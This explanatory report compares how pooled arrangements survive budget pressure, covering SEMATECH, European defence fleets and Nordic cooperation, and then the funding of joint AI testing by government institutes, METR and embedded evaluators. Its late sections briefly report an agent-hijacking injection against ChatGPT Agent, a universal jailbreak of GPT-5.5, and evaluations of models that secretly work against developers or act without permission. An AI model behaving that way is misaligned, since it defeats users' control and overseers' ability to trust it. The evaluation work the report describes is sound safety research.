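The government had initially committed to fund SEMATECH for five years, and GAO noted in 1992 that nobody had set criteria for when to stop. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that supervised the grants, wanted to give SEMATECH $80 million in 1993 and then spend the same amount each year on projects that best met the military's needs. Congressional committees recommended keeping the full $100 million.

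American chipmakers had overtaken their Japanese rivals in world sales by 1992, and in July 1994 SEMATECH's own board voted to continue without federal funding. SEMATECH (1997) reported to the Defense Department that the last grant, of $50 million, came in fiscal year 1996. By then the government had paid $848 million in total and the companies $863 million.

SEMATECH lost its public funding under unusually good conditions, which were a much easier test than a sudden cut during a recession would have been. Its industry had recovered, and it had about two years to prepare. The board may also have given up money it expected to lose anyway, since Irwin and Klenow mention reports of an informal understanding that the grants would end after ten years if the work succeeded.

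After the grants ended, members contributed more than they had before, according to Flamm and Wang. Companies had paid a little under $100 million a year on average, and by early 1998 SEMATECH's annual budget was $125 million, according to Dunn's *Globalization to be reality at SEMATECH* (1998). On those figures, the companies replaced about a third of the federal money. SEMATECH had about 800 employees when the board voted in 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sematech May Begin Phasing Out $90 Million in Federal Funding*, and about 500 by 1998.

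SEMATECH then brought in foreign companies, which it had previously refused to admit. In April 1998, ten American members and five foreign ones, including Philips, Siemens and Hyundai, formed a subsidiary called International SEMATECH. The combined budget rose to $160 million.

Two South Korean companies, Samsung and LG Semicon, withdrew from a joint project on larger silicon wafers that same year for financial reasons, during the Asian financial crisis. The project's vice-president told Dunn that both companies had said they would otherwise have joined International SEMATECH. Dunn estimated average dues at $5.3 million a year, only about 0.01% of Samsung's revenue.

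Despite the financial crisis, Hyundai joined as the other two Korean companies left. The exits did little damage to SEMATECH. The vice-president said they would not affect the project's budget, and Samsung later came back. *Chip Consortium Plans $600M UAlbany Expansion* (2007) lists Samsung among the 15 members.

Later in 1998, Motorola threatened to leave for a different reason. It paid $20 million a year, about a seventh of the budget at the time, and gave two years' notice that it would leave unless SEMATECH's research came closer to its interests, Tech Monitor reported. Motorola complained that priorities had changed when the foreign members joined. The notice period gave it time to bargain before it had to leave. SEMATECH also persuaded two other companies with doubts, Conexant and Lucent, to stay.

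### A narrower purpose

SEMATECH's first mission, in 1987, was to make the whole American chip industry capable of world leadership. By 1996 its mission was to create "shared competitive advantage" for its members. The consortium had previously accepted that other American companies would benefit from the equipment it helped improve, but once members were paying for everything, it put more emphasis on giving them an advantage over companies that did not pay.

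The government also lost much of its influence over SEMATECH's work. Congressional committees had recommended minimum spending on cleaner manufacturing in 1993, 1994 and 1995, which SEMATECH exceeded, and GAO had audited the consortium. These arrangements ended when federal funding did, although SEMATECH kept an environmental programme and invited DARPA to continue attending board meetings without a vote.

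CSIS credits SEMATECH's survival partly to its flexible grant terms, which let the consortium change its research as the industry changed. CSIS thinks a government contract with fixed goals would very likely have broken up the consortium. But this flexibility also allowed the change that LSI Logic, Micron and Harris objected to. SEMATECH survived by dropping some of the work its founders had agreed to fund, so its long life is only partial evidence that pooled research lasts.

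Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC left SEMATECH in 2015. That May, a public university in New York absorbed what remained, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor R&D Crisis?*. A post on the industry blog SemiWiki, *Rumor that Intel has quit Sematech confirmed by website?*, suggested that a few very large chipmakers could now spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a project alone and had less reason to share. This was an outsider's guess, but it is consistent with the original reason for pooling research. As the industry consolidated, each remaining company could spread the cost of its own research over more sales.

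## When have budget cuts created cooperation instead of ending it?

Between 2010 and 2012 European governments, the EU and NATO announced several plans to cooperate more closely because they had less money for defence. Most of these plans had few traceable results. But one project that grew out of them, a shared fleet of tanker aircraft, now has nine member countries. The cuts only started the talks on this project. Governments agreed to explore the idea in 2012, while budgets were falling, and ordered the first aircraft in 2016, when they were rising again.

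### What came of Lancaster House

In November 2010 Britain and France signed two defence treaties at Lancaster House in London. France had cut its defence budget by 3% that year, and Britain was about to cut its own by 7.5% over four years, according to Valasek's April 2011 report *Surviving austerity*.

Liberti (2011), in *Defence spending in Europe*, counted 17 agreements, ranging from officer training to a joint air and naval group. The two governments also planned to buy spare parts for the A400M jointly, share submarine technology, and form an expeditionary force whose units would train and deploy together.

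Britain and France also wanted each country's aircraft to fly from the other's carriers, but the plan lasted only eighteen months. French jets could not have used the new British carrier without catapults and arrestor wires. In May 2012 Philip Hammond, the British defence secretary, told Parliament that the cost of fitting them had roughly doubled, to about £2 billion. Britain dropped the plan to fit them and went back to a version of the F-35 that can land vertically.

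The second treaty, on nuclear weapons research, did produce a shared laboratory, at Valduc in eastern France, which began experiments in 2014. The two countries built it because they need very powerful X-ray machines to check that their ageing warheads still work without setting one off. Sharing the laboratory saved Britain from paying for its own, whereas adapting the carrier was an extra expense, so a government looking for savings had good reason to keep the laboratory and drop the adaptation.

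The expeditionary force also survived, and the two governments declared it ready for operations in 2020. Its units remain part of their national forces, so it probably costs little to keep.

### The declarations of 2010 to 2012

A few weeks after Lancaster House, Germany and Sweden proposed in a paper that EU countries pool more of their forces and equipment to make up for the cuts. Liberti places the paper within the "Ghent framework", a plan by the 27 EU defence ministers to produce concrete results from the end of 2011. The paper did not commit anyone to buying anything. Valasek reported around the same time that German defence officials wanted less pooling in future because some earlier projects had saved so little.

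In *EU ministers tackle defence austerity*, Valasek found the ministers' 2011 joint statement cautious. The ministers called for a "structured" and "long-term" approach but gave few specific guidelines. The European Defence Agency then drew up projects that smaller groups of countries could join, including air-to-air refuelling, field hospitals and pilot training.

NATO called its own version Smart Defence. Its secretary-general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, asked members to concentrate on priority projects, specialise in different military tasks and save money by working together, according to the Centre for European Reform (2012). Fifteen NATO countries agreed in 2012 to buy Global Hawk surveillance drones together, a purchase that Kanniainen and Lehtonen list as a Smart Defence project. NATO had received five of them by the end of 2020. But allies had been discussing a shared surveillance system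 since the 1990s, so they might well have bought the drones without the initiative.

Eight NATO countries also agreed in 2016 to buy guided bombs together. A legal obstacle had held up this kind of purchase. The United States had interpreted its rules as forbidding such sales to a group of countries, but it changed that interpretation shortly before the agreement.

The European Defence Agency's code of conduct on pooling and sharing, which ministers adopted on 19 November 2012, came closest to addressing budget cuts directly. Arnould (2012), then the agency's chief executive, described its main ideas a week later in *European Defence in the era of budgetary crisis*. Under the code, ministries should consider cooperation whenever they develop a new capability, and they should protect money already set aside for joint programmes from cuts.

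Protecting joint programmes means cutting national ones more deeply. Suppose a ministry spends €2 billion on equipment, a quarter of it on joint projects, and has to save €200 million. If it spreads the cut evenly, joint and national projects both shrink by 10%. If it spares the joint projects, national ones shrink by about 13%. The code only recommended sparing joint projects, and a minister who did so would have to defend the choice to domestic companies.

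The code that ministers adopted in 2012 had no visible effect. European joint procurement reached its low point the following year, although gaps in the reporting may hide some cuts that the code softened. The Norwegian research institute NUPI concludes that several attempts since the Cold War to transform European defence cooperation failed to improve it.

Counting initiatives also makes the response to the cuts look larger than it was, because the EU and NATO sometimes claimed the same project. The shared tanker fleet was part of both NATO's Smart Defence and the EU's pooling and sharing effort, according to the Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies' *Projet de loi 6940* (2016), the file on the bill that let Luxembourg join the fleet.

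### The C-17 fleet in Hungary

Valasek expected governments to save more by sharing units, bases and maintenance than by buying weapons together, because research, development and new equipment took up only about 20% of their defence budgets. The three C-17 transport aircraft that 12 countries operate from Pápa in Hungary are a test of this kind of sharing. Members finished signing the memorandum in September 2008 after two years of negotiation, so austerity did not create the fleet, but they had to pay for it through the years of cuts that followed.

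Denmark, Slovakia, Latvia and Italy dropped out before the aircraft arrived. Air & Space Forces Magazine later reported that Italy was considering a return and had offered one of its own bases for the aircraft, but it did not rejoin. Latvia, at least, may have left for financial reasons, as it cut its defence spending by almost half between 2008 and 2010.

The 12 countries that signed at that time stayed in the shared fleet, even when their budgets fell sharply. Bulgaria cut its defence budget by nearly 40% in 2010 and cancelled or reduced its own orders for transport planes, according to Valasek, but remained in the fleet. Lithuania cut its budget by 9% in 2009 and also stayed. Ocenosak (2019), writing for the US Air Force, listed the same 12 members on the fleet's tenth anniversary.

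Members can trade flying hours, according to U.S. Air Forces in Europe's *NATO forces a step closer to attaining C-17s*. A country whose budget has shrunk can therefore pass on hours it does not need and stay in the group. If it left, it would lose access to aircraft it had already helped pay for.

The group seems to have flown less than it planned. Members had signed up for 3,100 hours a year, and Defense Industry Daily's *SALIS' Sibling* reported that they expected to fly 3,165 in 2013. By then the fleet had flown about 12,000 hours in total. Ocenosak put the total at just over 27,000 by May 2019. The fleet therefore flew roughly 2,700 hours a year between those dates, about a tenth below the original commitment, yet no member left. The aircraft had also cost less than planned, and the group got back as much as $90 million.

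In 2020 Jennings reported that the members were considering more aircraft, new partners and an extension beyond 2038. So far the membership has not changed.

### How the tanker fleet grew

The tanker project began with a shortage that European forces noticed during the 2011 campaign in Libya, when the United States flew 75% of the refuelling missions. In November 2012, ten European countries signed a letter of intent to create a shared fleet. By early 2016 only five still planned to take part, and only the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the first contract that July. They ordered two aircraft, with options for up to six more if other countries joined, according to EuropaWire's *The Netherlands Ministry of Defence to acquire a pooled fleet* (2016).

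| Date | Countries taking part | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 10 signed a letter of intent | None ordered |
| July 2016 | 2 | 2 ordered |
| End of 2019 | 6 | 8 ordered |
| After Luxembourg and Belgium bought more hours | 6 | 10 ordered or planned |
| June 2025 | 8 | 12 planned by 2029 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 12 planned by 2029 |

Of the ten countries that signed the original letter of intent, only Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway belong to the tanker fleet today. The other five members, Germany, the Czech Republic, Sweden, Denmark and Finland, did not sign it. According to Airbus' *A330 Multinational MRTT Fleet* (2026), governments signed another letter of intent in July 2026, for a shared fleet of A400Ms. The tanker fleet's history suggests that the countries that pay for the A400Ms may not be those that signed the letter.

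Most of the growth came while defence budgets were rising. Luxembourg joined as part of a plan to raise its defence spending from 0.4% to 0.6% of GDP by 2020. Janes reported that Denmark estimated membership would cost about 7.4 billion kroner, or just over $1 billion, between 2025 and 2033. The timing fits Giegerich's expectation that cooperation would increase only after governments had dealt with their immediate deficits. It also fits the simpler explanation that governments bought tankers once they could afford them.

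### What a share of the tankers costs

Each country states how many flying hours it wants per year and pays in proportion. Luxembourg signed up for 200 hours in 2016 and later raised this to 1,200, for which it pays 12.121% of the programme's total costs, according to *Projet de loi 7513* (Bausch, 2019), the bill in which Bausch, as defence minister, asked parliament for the money. That share corresponds to 1,200 hours out of 9,900, or 1,100 hours a year for each of the fleet's nine aircraft. When Belgium asked for 1,100 more hours, the group added a tenth aircraft, Chronicle.lu reported in *Luxembourg, MMF Partners Sign MoU Formalising Addition of A330*.

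Each hour appears to have become cheaper for Luxembourg as the fleet grew. Its original spending limit was €172 million over 30 years, or about €28,700 an hour. The new limit was €598 million, or about €16,600 an hour. The real saving could be much smaller than the 40% these limits suggest, because they are legal ceilings in the prices of different years. The first may also have included a larger safety margin, since nobody yet knew how many countries would join.

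The new limit consists of €259 million for buying aircraft, due by 2025, and €339 million for running them. Luxembourg could not take an aircraft with it if it left, because NATO owns them all. If it left with 20 years to go, it would save about €226 million in running costs but give up 24,000 flying hours on aircraft it had already helped buy. The saving is about €9,400 per hour, so leaving would make sense only if Luxembourg no longer needed the flights or could get them elsewhere for less. It might also owe the other members compensation.

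The ministers who drafted the 2016 bill noted that Luxembourg's payments could change if a country withdrew or joined, but promised that the total would stay below the limit. The limit protects Luxembourg's taxpayers, but the other members would have to find any money needed beyond it.

Larger countries have often preferred to buy their own tankers. In 2012 Arnould hoped that France, which was about to replace its tankers, would use its expertise to help establish a European fleet, but France bought its own aircraft. Italy ordered six tankers for itself in April 2026, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Italy Selects Airbus A330 MRTT After Cancelling KC-46 Pegasus Order* (2026).

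Spain and Poland both signed the 2012 letter but have since left the original project. They are now buying at least seven of the same type of aircraft together, outside the shared fleet, rather than each buying alone. Spain approved up to €5.4 billion for this in August 2026 (Singsit, 2026, *Spain clears $6.3bn joint Airbus tanker deal with Poland*). Poland planned to pay for part of its purchase through the EU's SAFE scheme.

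### How much did Nordic cooperation save?

Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden set up Nordic Defence Cooperation (NORDEFCO) in November 2009. OSW (2024), a Polish research centre, describes it as partly a response to defence budgets that were too small. It had the clearest cost-saving aim of any arrangement in this period and is one of the few to have estimated its savings. NORDEFCO estimated on its website that joint development, purchasing and maintenance would save €100 million over 15 years.

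That is less than €7 million a year. Iceland has no armed forces, so if the other four countries shared the savings equally, each would gain about €1.7 million a year, a tiny part of its defence budget.

It is also unclear how NORDEFCO calculated the figure. Kanniainen and Lehtonen, who cite it, give no method and say it is about the only public estimate of its kind. They wrote in 2018, when NORDEFCO was less than nine years old, so the 15 years must include either a forecast or savings from earlier Nordic projects.

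Any such estimate depends on what the countries would have done on their own. Suppose they buy 100 vehicles together for €1 million each, and officials believe separate orders would have cost €1.05 million each. They can claim a saving of €5 million, but if the negotiations cost €2 million in staff time, the real saving is €3 million. A country that would otherwise have kept its old vehicles for another five years may have saved nothing. Kanniainen and Lehtonen also cite a NATO report which found that data on savings are usually secret, too complex to assess or not comparable before and after.

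Another study they cite concluded that the Nordic countries could make only limited savings by buying together, because they tend to want different equipment at different times. Their record supports this. Norway chose the American F-35 over Sweden's Gripen fighter in 2008 and later pulled out of Archer, a joint project with Sweden. The two countries did buy military trucks together, after delays.

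Simpler equipment has caused fewer problems. The journalist Howe, reporting on a joint Nordic purchase of small drones, mentions a common combat uniform as an earlier success. More recently, *Nordic and Baltic nations progress joint CV90 acquisition plan* (Prus, 2025) reports that Finland, Sweden and Norway joined Lithuania, Estonia and the Netherlands in planning a possible joint purchase of CV90 armoured vehicles. Defence budgets were growing fast by then, so Nordic cooperation has outlasted the shortage of money that helped start it.

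### Why did some of these arrangements last?

The evidence is mixed for the common explanation that small groups find it easier to agree. In its favour, two countries placed the first tanker order without waiting for the other eight that had signed the letter. But the tanker fleet now has nine members and the C-17 group has 12, while the Czech Republic and Slovakia failed in three of their four attempts to buy equipment together. Valasek thought those two were natural partners because they had armed forces of similar size, a shared past and similar languages.

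He also expected cooperation to work best between countries of similar size, because small countries worry that a large partner will ignore them. Both shared fleets contradict this. The United States belongs to the C-17 group alongside Estonia and Slovenia, and Germany took half of the tanker fleet's hours when that fleet had six members. Paying by the hour may make size less important, because a small country can buy a small share and know what it will get.

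Similar needs appear to matter more. Every member of the tanker fleet can use the same aircraft, and because they bought an existing model, they had little to argue about. The Nordic countries disagreed over helicopters and fighters, which each wanted for different jobs. But Britain and France, whose armed forces are among the most alike in Europe, gave up their carrier plan when the price rose.

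A third possible reason is that members could not afford the equipment alone. That is true of Luxembourg, and probably of most countries in the C-17 group. It cannot explain why Germany joined the tanker fleet, or why the United States, which has a large C-17 fleet of its own, belongs to the shared fleet in Hungary. But it helps explain why France, Spain and Italy, which could all pay for their own tankers, stayed out of the tanker fleet.

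Regular use should also discourage members from leaving, because they would notice the loss at once. Airbus says the tanker crews are on call year-round and can depart within 24 hours. But the group that charters Antonov freighters lost members even though it also used its aircraft regularly. Regular use may therefore matter less than what members have already paid, since the C-17 countries bought their aircraft in advance and the charter group did not.

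Control over the shared equipment may also matter. Valasek found that governments feared being dragged into a partner's war, or being refused the use of shared forces when they needed them. Britain and the Netherlands could not agree on terms for sending their joint amphibious force to Afghanistan. Belgium and the Netherlands train their frigate crews and buy spare parts together but keep separate ships, so either can sail without the other. According to Bausch, members of the tanker fleet also decide for themselves how to use their hours, and none has to contribute to a particular military operation.

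## Who pays for joint testing of AI systems, and what binds the partners?

In late 2026, most joint testing of AI systems has no shared budget. Government institutes divide the work and appear to pay for their own part. AI companies make separate agreements with each outside evaluator, and the best-known evaluator, METR, relies mainly on donations. No partner owns a share of an asset as expensive as a tanker aircraft, and the published terms contain nothing like the termination liability in a weapons contract.

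### How ten governments test together

The main forum for government testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which its members founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They meet, publish guidance and run joint testing exercises.

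The third of these exercises, in 2025, was the largest up to that point. It tested AI agents, systems that plan their own steps and use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. The institutes wanted to learn how to test agents properly more than they wanted to rank models, and they left the models' names out of their results. Every member except the United States took part.

Singapore led tests of whether agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud, and Britain led tests of hacking skills, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Japan as a third leader. The table shows what each participant did.

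| Participant | Leaks and fraud | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the work and prepared the English data | None listed |
| Britain | None listed | Led the work and ran tests |
| Australia | Checked the English data, translated tasks and judged results | Ran tests and analysed the records |
| Canada | Translated tasks and judged results | Analysed the records |
| EU | None listed | Ran tests and analysed the records |
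| France | Wrote tasks, varied the test settings, translated and judged results | None listed |
| Japan | Checked the English data, translated tasks and judged results | None listed |
| Kenya | Wrote tasks, translated and judged results | Analysed the records |
| South Korea | Checked the English data, varied the test settings, translated and judged results | Analysed the records |

In Singapore's part, the institutes tested two models as agents, giving them about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people who knew each language checked the verdicts. In English the agents passed about 40% of the time. The best combinations of model and risk reached only 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise based on ordinary conversation. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison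 is rough.

The judging models disagreed with the human checkers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. This gives the institutes a practical reason to cooperate. Even with tasks machine-translated into Kiswahili, Singapore would have needed Kiswahili speakers to tell whether an agent had behaved safely.

For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two public sets of exercises, Cybench and Intercode, on two open models. They began with identical settings, which allowed each model ten attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, or 25 million per task. Each institute then changed different settings to see which ones affected the results.

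Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, which matters because evaluators or their hosts pay for the computing. One model became less accurate as the testers raised its "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, while the other hardly changed. The institutes also found software faults in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, and these could make a model look less dangerous than it is.

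### Does the Network have a budget?

The Network appears to have no common budget. Neither UK AISI nor Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources mentions dues or a joint fund in its account of the third exercise. The participants contributed work instead. Australia drew on researchers from five organisations, including Data61, which is part of the national science agency CSIRO, and the security company Mileva Security Labs. Most likely, each government paid for its own staff, contractors and computing.

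The Network's public documents also contain no notice period or payment for leaving. A member can skip an exercise and stay in the Network, as the United States did in 2025. Members are less tightly bound than in any other arrangement discussed so far, including the Antonov charter, whose members signed up for several years at a time.

A partner's departure would also do less damage than in a shared fleet. If Kenya had dropped out of the 2025 exercise, the others would have lost its tasks and its Kiswahili speakers, but their own costs would have stayed about the same. Losing Singapore or Britain would have been much worse, because each organised half of the exercise.

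In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and finished their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It explains how to choose a test, set it up so that others can compare the results, and find errors. It covers only tests that a computer can mark, and leaves out red-teaming and most of the special problems of testing agents. Anyone can read it free of charge, so a government that left the Network could still use it and the next edition.

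The guidance also warns that outside evaluators will often be short of resources and recommends weighing the number of test runs against their cost. France's institute, INESIA, published separate advice on the same problem. According to UK AISI, the advice recommends starting with light tests and going deeper only if they show signs of something important.

### What governments spend at home

If each institute covers its own costs, the Network depends on ten separate budgets of very unequal size. In October 2026 the British government promised another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The government also announced £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory at the same time.

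The budget of the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is usually put at about $10 million a year. Britain's £120 million is roughly $160 million. The government's announcement gave no period for spending it, but even spread over four years it would come to $40 million a year, four times CAISI's budget and on top of the British institute's existing funding. CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that CAISI's head resigned in July 2026 after three months.

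The British money is a national commitment, and the announcement reserves none of it for joint work. A well-funded institute can lead an exercise and support partners that have less to spend, but the Network would then rely heavily on one government's funding, as the tanker fleet once relied on Germany.

In Europe, private donors pay for some of the work behind public testing. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, says the EU's AI Office must enforce rules on the riskiest models but lacks the capacity to do so. It described a $500,000 grant to the nonprofit FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate their users, which FAR.AI is developing for a consortium serving the AI Office. Another $200,000 was for Apart Research, which runs similar evaluations. Founders Pledge was raising money for these groups, so it had reason to stress the shortage. If it is right, a fall in donations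 could weaken government testing even if public budgets are not cut.

### Agreements between institutes and companies

An institute can test a published model without anyone's permission, but it needs the developer's help to test one before release. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with both the American and British institutes, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). The company gives the governments' testers early access, and its account mentions no fee in either direction.

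Both sides can gain from joint testing. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf, and found two security flaws that OpenAI had not known about. The testers at first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws harmless. But when they combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent through misleading instructions, they could take over a user's session in about half of their attempts. A company would normally pay a security firm for such work, so it has a commercial reason to keep the agreement even without a legal duty.

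A company has less interest in testing when it might delay a release. Britain's institute examined GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a way around all the model's safeguards against hacking requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly check the final version before its release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). No company was obliged to wait for the institute's approval or follow its advice.

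### What companies pool with one another

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. They called it a joint evaluation, but each company used its own tests and published its own results, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Each also switched off some of its models' outer safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic found some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models did less well at resisting jailbreaks than at following the right instructions.

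The exchange probably cost each company little more than staff time and computing. Neither had to pay the other or promise to do it again.

The companies' standing body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on safety together. That year the four companies and several philanthropic donors also pooled an initial sum of more than $10 million in a new AI Safety Fund for outside research. The Fund's current balance and the Forum's membership dues are unclear, so it is hard to judge how much the companies would save by leaving.

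Britain's AI Security Institute created a larger and more recent fund, the Alignment Project, to pay for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. The fund had more than £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The coalition behind the fund also includes Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Australian AI Safety Institute, according to Republic World's *OpenAI, Microsoft Join UK-led Global Coalition To Safeguard AI Development* (2026).

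The institute distributes the money through its own selection process, and OpenAI has no say in which projects win. Most projects receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing time, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries.

OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total funding. If OpenAI gave nothing to a later round of the same size, the fund could support about a fifth less research but would not have to close. A company that stopped paying would also keep its access to published results. The project therefore closely resembles pooled defence research, which partners can also leave without losing much. However, it funds research that may improve testing and does not run a joint testing programme.

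### Who funds the independent evaluators?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do without human help and whether they might escape control. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started its work in 2022, and it became a separate organisation in 2023.

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. If they pay over three years, METR will get about $24 million a year, not quite twice what it received in 2024.

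That is still far more than METR had been asking for. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in total. Money may no longer be its main constraint. Barnes said that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

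METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments (METR, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies or made at their direction (METR, *Why donate?*). A company whose revenue falls therefore has no METR fee to cut.

The companies do support METR in kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Agents use many tokens on long tasks, so this help could be worth a lot. A company could withdraw its help at any time, and no donor could replace access to an unreleased model. METR has tested some models after release without the developer's help, including two from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

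METR has also come closest to running a joint test across companies. For its 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let it study whether AI agents used internally might start operating without permission. The four companies worked with the same evaluator but did not have to fund it jointly. If one had refused, METR could have continued with the other three.

Donor funding can also come largely from one source. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds difficult tests, received $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Coefficient had given it another $3.3 million earlier that year. Such an organisation could be hurt more if one funder changed its priorities than if a recession slightly reduced the gifts of many donors.

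Vals AI is a company that sells evaluations of how well models do the work of particular industries. It raised $40 million from investors in August 2026, and CNBC reported that its staff grew that year from eight to about 30. Its investors will want a return, so it needs customers, whereas METR needs donors who think its research is worth paying for.

### The conditions evaluators want

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. A few days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is an industry group for evaluators. Its signatories wanted:

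- evaluators that no leading AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the company they assess, and whose pay does not depend on their findings;
- several evaluation organisations at each company, with different expertise, which can say publicly where they disagree;
- openness about methods, access and results, with only limited and temporary redactions;
- protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report;
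- the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors.

The first condition allows a company to pay its evaluator as long as the payment does not depend on the result. A fixed fee can still influence an evaluator that hopes to win the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might wonder whether it would lose business after an unfavourable report. The fourth condition is meant to address this, although the signatories did not say who should provide the money.

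They have an interest in the answer, since many of them run evaluation organisations. Their demands are still a useful standard for judging the agreements that followed.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic has given six METR researchers access close to that of its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. The researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them like colleagues.

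METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. The company can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may then tell readers what kind of material is missing and whether it agrees with the removal.

This is the top level of a three-level system, and METR is the only evaluator on it. Evaluators on the middle level see less but can publish without approval. On the lowest level, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

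These terms meet most of the Forum's conditions on access and publication, but as reported they set no minimum period and don't require Anthropic to give notice before ending the arrangement. Motorola had to give SEMATECH two years' notice, and used the time to bargain. An evaluator whose access can end at short notice has much less to bargain with, apart from the bad publicity its removal would cause.

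Anthropic pays for a second group of evaluators, from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. They will test safeguards and whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said it would fund them directly because the work was urgent, CNBC reported. Anthropic expected METR and other nonprofits to use their own money.

A budget cut at Anthropic could therefore affect Accenture and METR differently. Anthropic would save money by ending Accenture's contract but would save almost nothing by removing METR. Accenture is a large firm that could move its staff to other clients, whereas METR exists to do this work and has already raised money for it.

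Anthropic said that in the long term, money for evaluators should come from "pooled or government sources" rather than direct payment. A common fund would make an evaluator less dependent on any one company's opinion of its reports. It would also create the problem that defence ministries face when a partner leaves. If six companies split a yearly bill of $71 million equally, each would pay about $12 million. If one left, the other five would have to pay about $14 million each or accept less testing.

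### OpenAI's four assessors

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. On 16 November 2026 it announced agreements with four organisations whose staff will study its models during training and internal use. The table draws on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

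| Assessor | What it will examine | Agreed period or stage |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the systems meant to detect such behaviour | First assessment agreed in outline, second still under discussion |
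| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own safety tests after training are good enough | Further work planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | No end date announced |

METR will choose what to look for in one reinforcement learning run, within limits on access and resources that it and OpenAI agree on. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success.

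Who pays for the work is less clear than who does what. METR takes no payment for assessments, so it presumably funds this one itself. OpenAI will provide Apollo with tools and computing, but it is unclear from reports of the agreements whether it also pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire. Goodfire's work looks most like an ordinary contract, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. A purchase would have broken the Forum's condition on ownership.

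Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it agreed not to withhold information simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

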